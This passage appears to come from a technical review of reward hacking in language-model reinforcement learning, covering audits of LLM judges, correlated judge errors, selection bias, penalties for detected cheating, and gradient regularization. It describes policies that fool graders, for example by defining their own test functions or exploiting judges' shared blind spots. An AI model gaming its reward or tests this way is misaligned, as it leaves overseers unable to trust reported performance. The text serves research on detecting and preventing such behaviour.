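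Agreement was weakest on a task whose labels were random coin flips, so an honest model could be right only half the time on average. Kappa was 0.52, and one judge classified 11.7% of runs as reward hacking while the other classified 21.0%. The judges differed in how much luck they allowed for. The smallest public test sets had only 20 rows, and accuracy on 20 coin flips has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points from luck alone.

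The hidden test set provides better evidence than a second judge, because the researchers built it to make the shortcut fail. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public to the hidden test set was 25 points in runs labelled as reward hacking and 0.5 points in the others. But the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so Prasad and colleagues treat this difference as a check on coherence, not as independent validation. A developer could withhold those scores from the judges and then use them to test the verdicts.

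### How much a panel of judges adds

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides roughly as much independent information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models made little difference, since frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

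Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern on a task where models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

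These results weaken audits such as the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, because any exploit that fooled even one member of their panel would have made their exploitation rate too low. Changing the type of automatic judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different kind of automatic grader.

Training against a panel doesn't remove the errors its judges share. In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent. Using the strict panel as the reward did not prevent reward hacking. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, the policy learns to refuse, and that the problem persists with a jury of judges.

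The best remedy is a check that works differently from the grader, such as an answer key, a hidden test set or a program that runs the code. In mathematics, the check can also be a judge that commits to its own answer before considering the policy's. When Zhou used such a judge as the training reward, its false-positive rate stayed at zero throughout training.

For essays or medical advice, developers need a set of trusted human labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share, and some of their tests used 100 labelled examples. But if a flaw occurs in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely, so it would be better to take many of the examples from the trained policy's highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are more likely to appear.

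The result of an audit also depends on whose ratings it uses. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by experts and by crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, so reliability could not show which group to trust. Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide whose judgement defines a good answer.

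Developers can also test an auditor by altering outputs in known ways. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges this way in four subject areas. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes in register that should not affect a verdict, but only 0.319 for responding to changes in what a text claimed. They usually noticed when a claim covered more cases, but often missed it when a claim became more definite. An auditor with that weakness would often miss a policy that had learned to sound too certain.

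### Audit scores used for selection

Choosing a policy by its audit score can inflate that score considerably, even if the score is never part of the reward. If twenty versions all have a true pass rate of 50% and a developer audits each on 100 different prompts, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest score will then be about 9 points above the true rate on average. Selecting by the difference between training and audit gains can be worse, because differences are often noisier than the scores, as in the New York audits.

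*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes developers who chose versions of a policy using tests of about 36 questions, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Two peak scores of 66.7% and 41.7% fell to 55.6% and 35.0% in a later check with 500 samples.

Using more prompts reduces the role of luck but does not correct the auditor's errors. A version that has learned to fool the auditor may still get the highest audit score on 10,000 prompts. Tuning a grader by the audit score carries the same risk. A developer who tries thirty sets of grading instructions and keeps the one whose policy does best on the audit is selecting partly for exploits that the auditor misses.

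Patching a known flaw also makes the audit less informative. Suppose an audit reveals that the policy praises itself, and the developer changes the grader to penalize self-praise. The audit score will probably rise, and the policy may have improved. But the developer has trained away the fault the audit was good at finding, so the higher score is weak evidence that the policy has no others. After Lyu and colleagues closed the first loophole a policy had exploited, the policy soon exploited another.

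Developers can reduce these problems by using separate questions for selection and auditing. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) uses one set of questions to choose a version of a model, a fresh set to measure how much a further update improves it, and a third to estimate its performance in use. Each fresh question requires two model calls, because both versions must answer it, while a reused question requires only one. But the chosen version's score on the reused questions is probably too high, which would make the update look less helpful than it is. Fresh questions only correct for luck, so the final check should also use an auditor that played no part in the earlier choices.

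An audit can leak information through its scores even if its questions stay secret. In a simulation from *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an optimizer saw only its audit scores and repeatedly adjusted its model in response. When the audit reused the same questions, the optimizer's score on them exceeded its score on fresh questions by 3.24 on average, about twice the paper's threshold of 1.64 for a valid audit. Drawing a new subsample each time reduced the gap to 1.37, and rounding the scores or releasing only one score eliminated it.

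In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model repeated testing as a game between an evaluator and a company that trains for the evaluator's tests. Over time the company learns which tasks tend to appear, much as teachers can anticipate audit questions. If the company has seen m test tasks and N tasks matter to society, the upper bound on the resulting loss is proportional to m/(m + N). With N = 400 and ten tasks per round, this ratio is 9% after four rounds and 50% after forty.

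Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend continually correcting the mix of tasks to cover what earlier tests neglected. Their result assumes the company starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter. A developer auditing its own grader can apply the result by replacing audit prompts regularly and giving the training team as few intermediate scores as possible.

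### Strong checks that change the reward

A thorough check often takes too many resources to run on every answer, so a developer may prefer to check only some answers and use the results to correct the rewards during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to check and how to penalize cheating in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In their main experiment, a Qwen3-4B policy solved programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. It could cheat by defining its own test function, which the grader ran. The stronger check was the problem's real test suite. Training started from a policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers.

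The penalty has to be harsher than the reward for an ordinary failure. Suppose four of the 16 answers in a GRPO group cheat and the other 12 fail. If each detected cheat received the same reward as a failure, all 16 rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on training. The policy could then keep learning to cheat from groups that nobody checked. Li and colleagues instead gave a detected cheat

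2b − a

where a is the reward for a pass and b the reward for a failure. With a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, a detected cheat receives −2.5. If every cheat in the example is detected, each answer's advantage keeps its size but changes sign, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

The method checks the groups with the fewest passes first, because cheating gains most there. If k of the 16 answers pass, each pass has an advantage of

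√(15(16 − k) / 16k)

This is 3.75 when one answer passes and 0.97 when eight do. The same effect probably made exploitation more likely on hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The table compares this method with random checks. Both used the same penalty and had a budget of about a third of the passing answers.

| Answers that received the stronger check | Share of answers that cheated, last 10 of 40 steps |
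|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passing answers, at random | 46–56% |
| All passes in random groups | 36–52% |
| All passes in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The successful method also used about half as many checks as either random method, because the number of passes fell as cheating disappeared. Both the penalty and the budget mattered. When detected cheats received only the reward for a failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left the cheating rate at 46%. With the full penalty, a budget of 10% of passes left cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs, while a budget of 20% nearly eliminated it in both.

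These checks are a good way to improve a reward, but they no longer count as an audit. The policy now trains against a combination of the weaker grader and the stronger check, so it can learn to exploit errors that both make. Li and colleagues also used the stronger check to measure how often the policy cheated, so an exploit that passed it would have counted as a correct answer. They acknowledge that the policy would tend to exploit blind spots in the stronger check. Their main measures also did not detect a change in answer length, which they found only by examining lengths directly.

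Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the stronger check's verdict. The share of answers that defined their own test function, whether or not they solved the problem, fell below 0.4% with the successful method but was 84–95% when the checks went to random groups. A developer using this method would still need a separate audit of a different kind, such as having programmers read a random sample of the passing answers. If those readings start to affect the reward, they become part of the grader too.

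### The same judge under different training methods

Even a sound audit describes only the training runs it covers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used different training methods to train small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against one judge. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

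One method used no safeguard, and another used the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The third, gradient regularization, maximizes

average training score − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the average score changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that exploits often depend on narrow quirks, such as a particular arrangement of brackets, so the score falls sharply when the policy changes slightly. Penalizing steep gradients should steer training away from such exploits without requiring the policy to stay close to its starting point.

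The table shows accuracy on test problems. In the last column, a fixed rule checked the answers instead of the judge.

| Training method | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

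Without a safeguard, training against the judge almost destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. With gradient regularization, training against the same judge produced a policy within 8 points of the one trained with the fixed rule. The judge would therefore look useless as a target in an audit of the first run and fairly good in an audit of the second. Averaging the results would also mislead, because the three trained policies have a mean accuracy of 42% and none of them scored close to that.

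These results come from very small models, and Ackermann and colleagues report averages over three runs only for the smaller policy. Their theory assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. They also warn that gradient regularization could favour an exploit whose score changes little when the policy changes. The effect of a KL penalty can depend heavily on the setting, since it prevented the collapse here but not the reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

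The starting policy also matters. Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited its judges only after the researchers had trained it to produce the flawed patterns. Resistance to reward hacking therefore depends on the grader, the policy and the training method together.

Some of it may still carry over between similar policies. Wang trained two policies against each of four judges and measured the fooled fraction, the share of each judge's initial room for false positives that training used up.

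| Judge | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The judges rank in the same order for both policies, and the results differ much more between judges than between policies. But both policies came from the same model family and were trained in the same way, so this is weak evidence about other policies and training methods. A developer should report audit results separately for each policy, training method and amount of optimization, and repeat the audit when any of them changes. If a published grader needs a single summary figure, the worst result is safer than the average, though an untested combination could still be worse.

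### Weights that anticipate the response

Economists approach the problem differently. Instead of testing how a policy responds to a score, they try to design a score that will produce a good response. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this idea to benchmarks. In their model, a designer publishes the weight of each test item, and an AI company then decides how much to invest in improving each kind of performance. For a single item, the best weight is

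v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply the company can improve performance on it, s is the variance of the noise in its score, and r is the company's aversion to risk. Suppose w = 1 and rs = 1 for each of two items. If x is 4 for one and 0.25 for the other, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A noisy item that is expensive to improve gets less weight because the company bears a lot of risk for little progress. The full formula for several items also accounts for investments that improve more than one of them.

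The researchers estimated these properties for items from OLMES, a collection of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers how they wanted AI involved in their jobs. They estimated improvability by comparing 4-billion-parameter models that had received different training, and noise from repeated training runs of a 410-million-parameter model. The most efficient way to improve an item was training on example answers for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35% and further pretraining for 14%. Improvability therefore also depends on the training method, so weights suited to one method may not suit another.

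Haupt and colleagues did not combine their estimates into a final set of weights. They acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and many others. Their simplest model assumes a linear score, normally distributed noise and a single company, though extensions relax some of these assumptions.

The model counts any expected rise in an item's score as a real improvement, which is a more serious problem for graders. Suppose an item has w = 1 and rs = 1, and a newly discovered exploit raises its apparent improvability from 1 to 9. The formula then raises the item's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the developer should trust the item less. To avoid this, the developer would have to estimate improvability from gains that carry over to an independent audit, so the formula cannot replace the audit.

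A company may avoid investing in an item with a noisy score, but standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so it has no risk aversion (r = 0). The formula then gives v = w, so each item's weight is its value. This rule is still useful for rubrics like those Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which gave little weight to avoiding errors.
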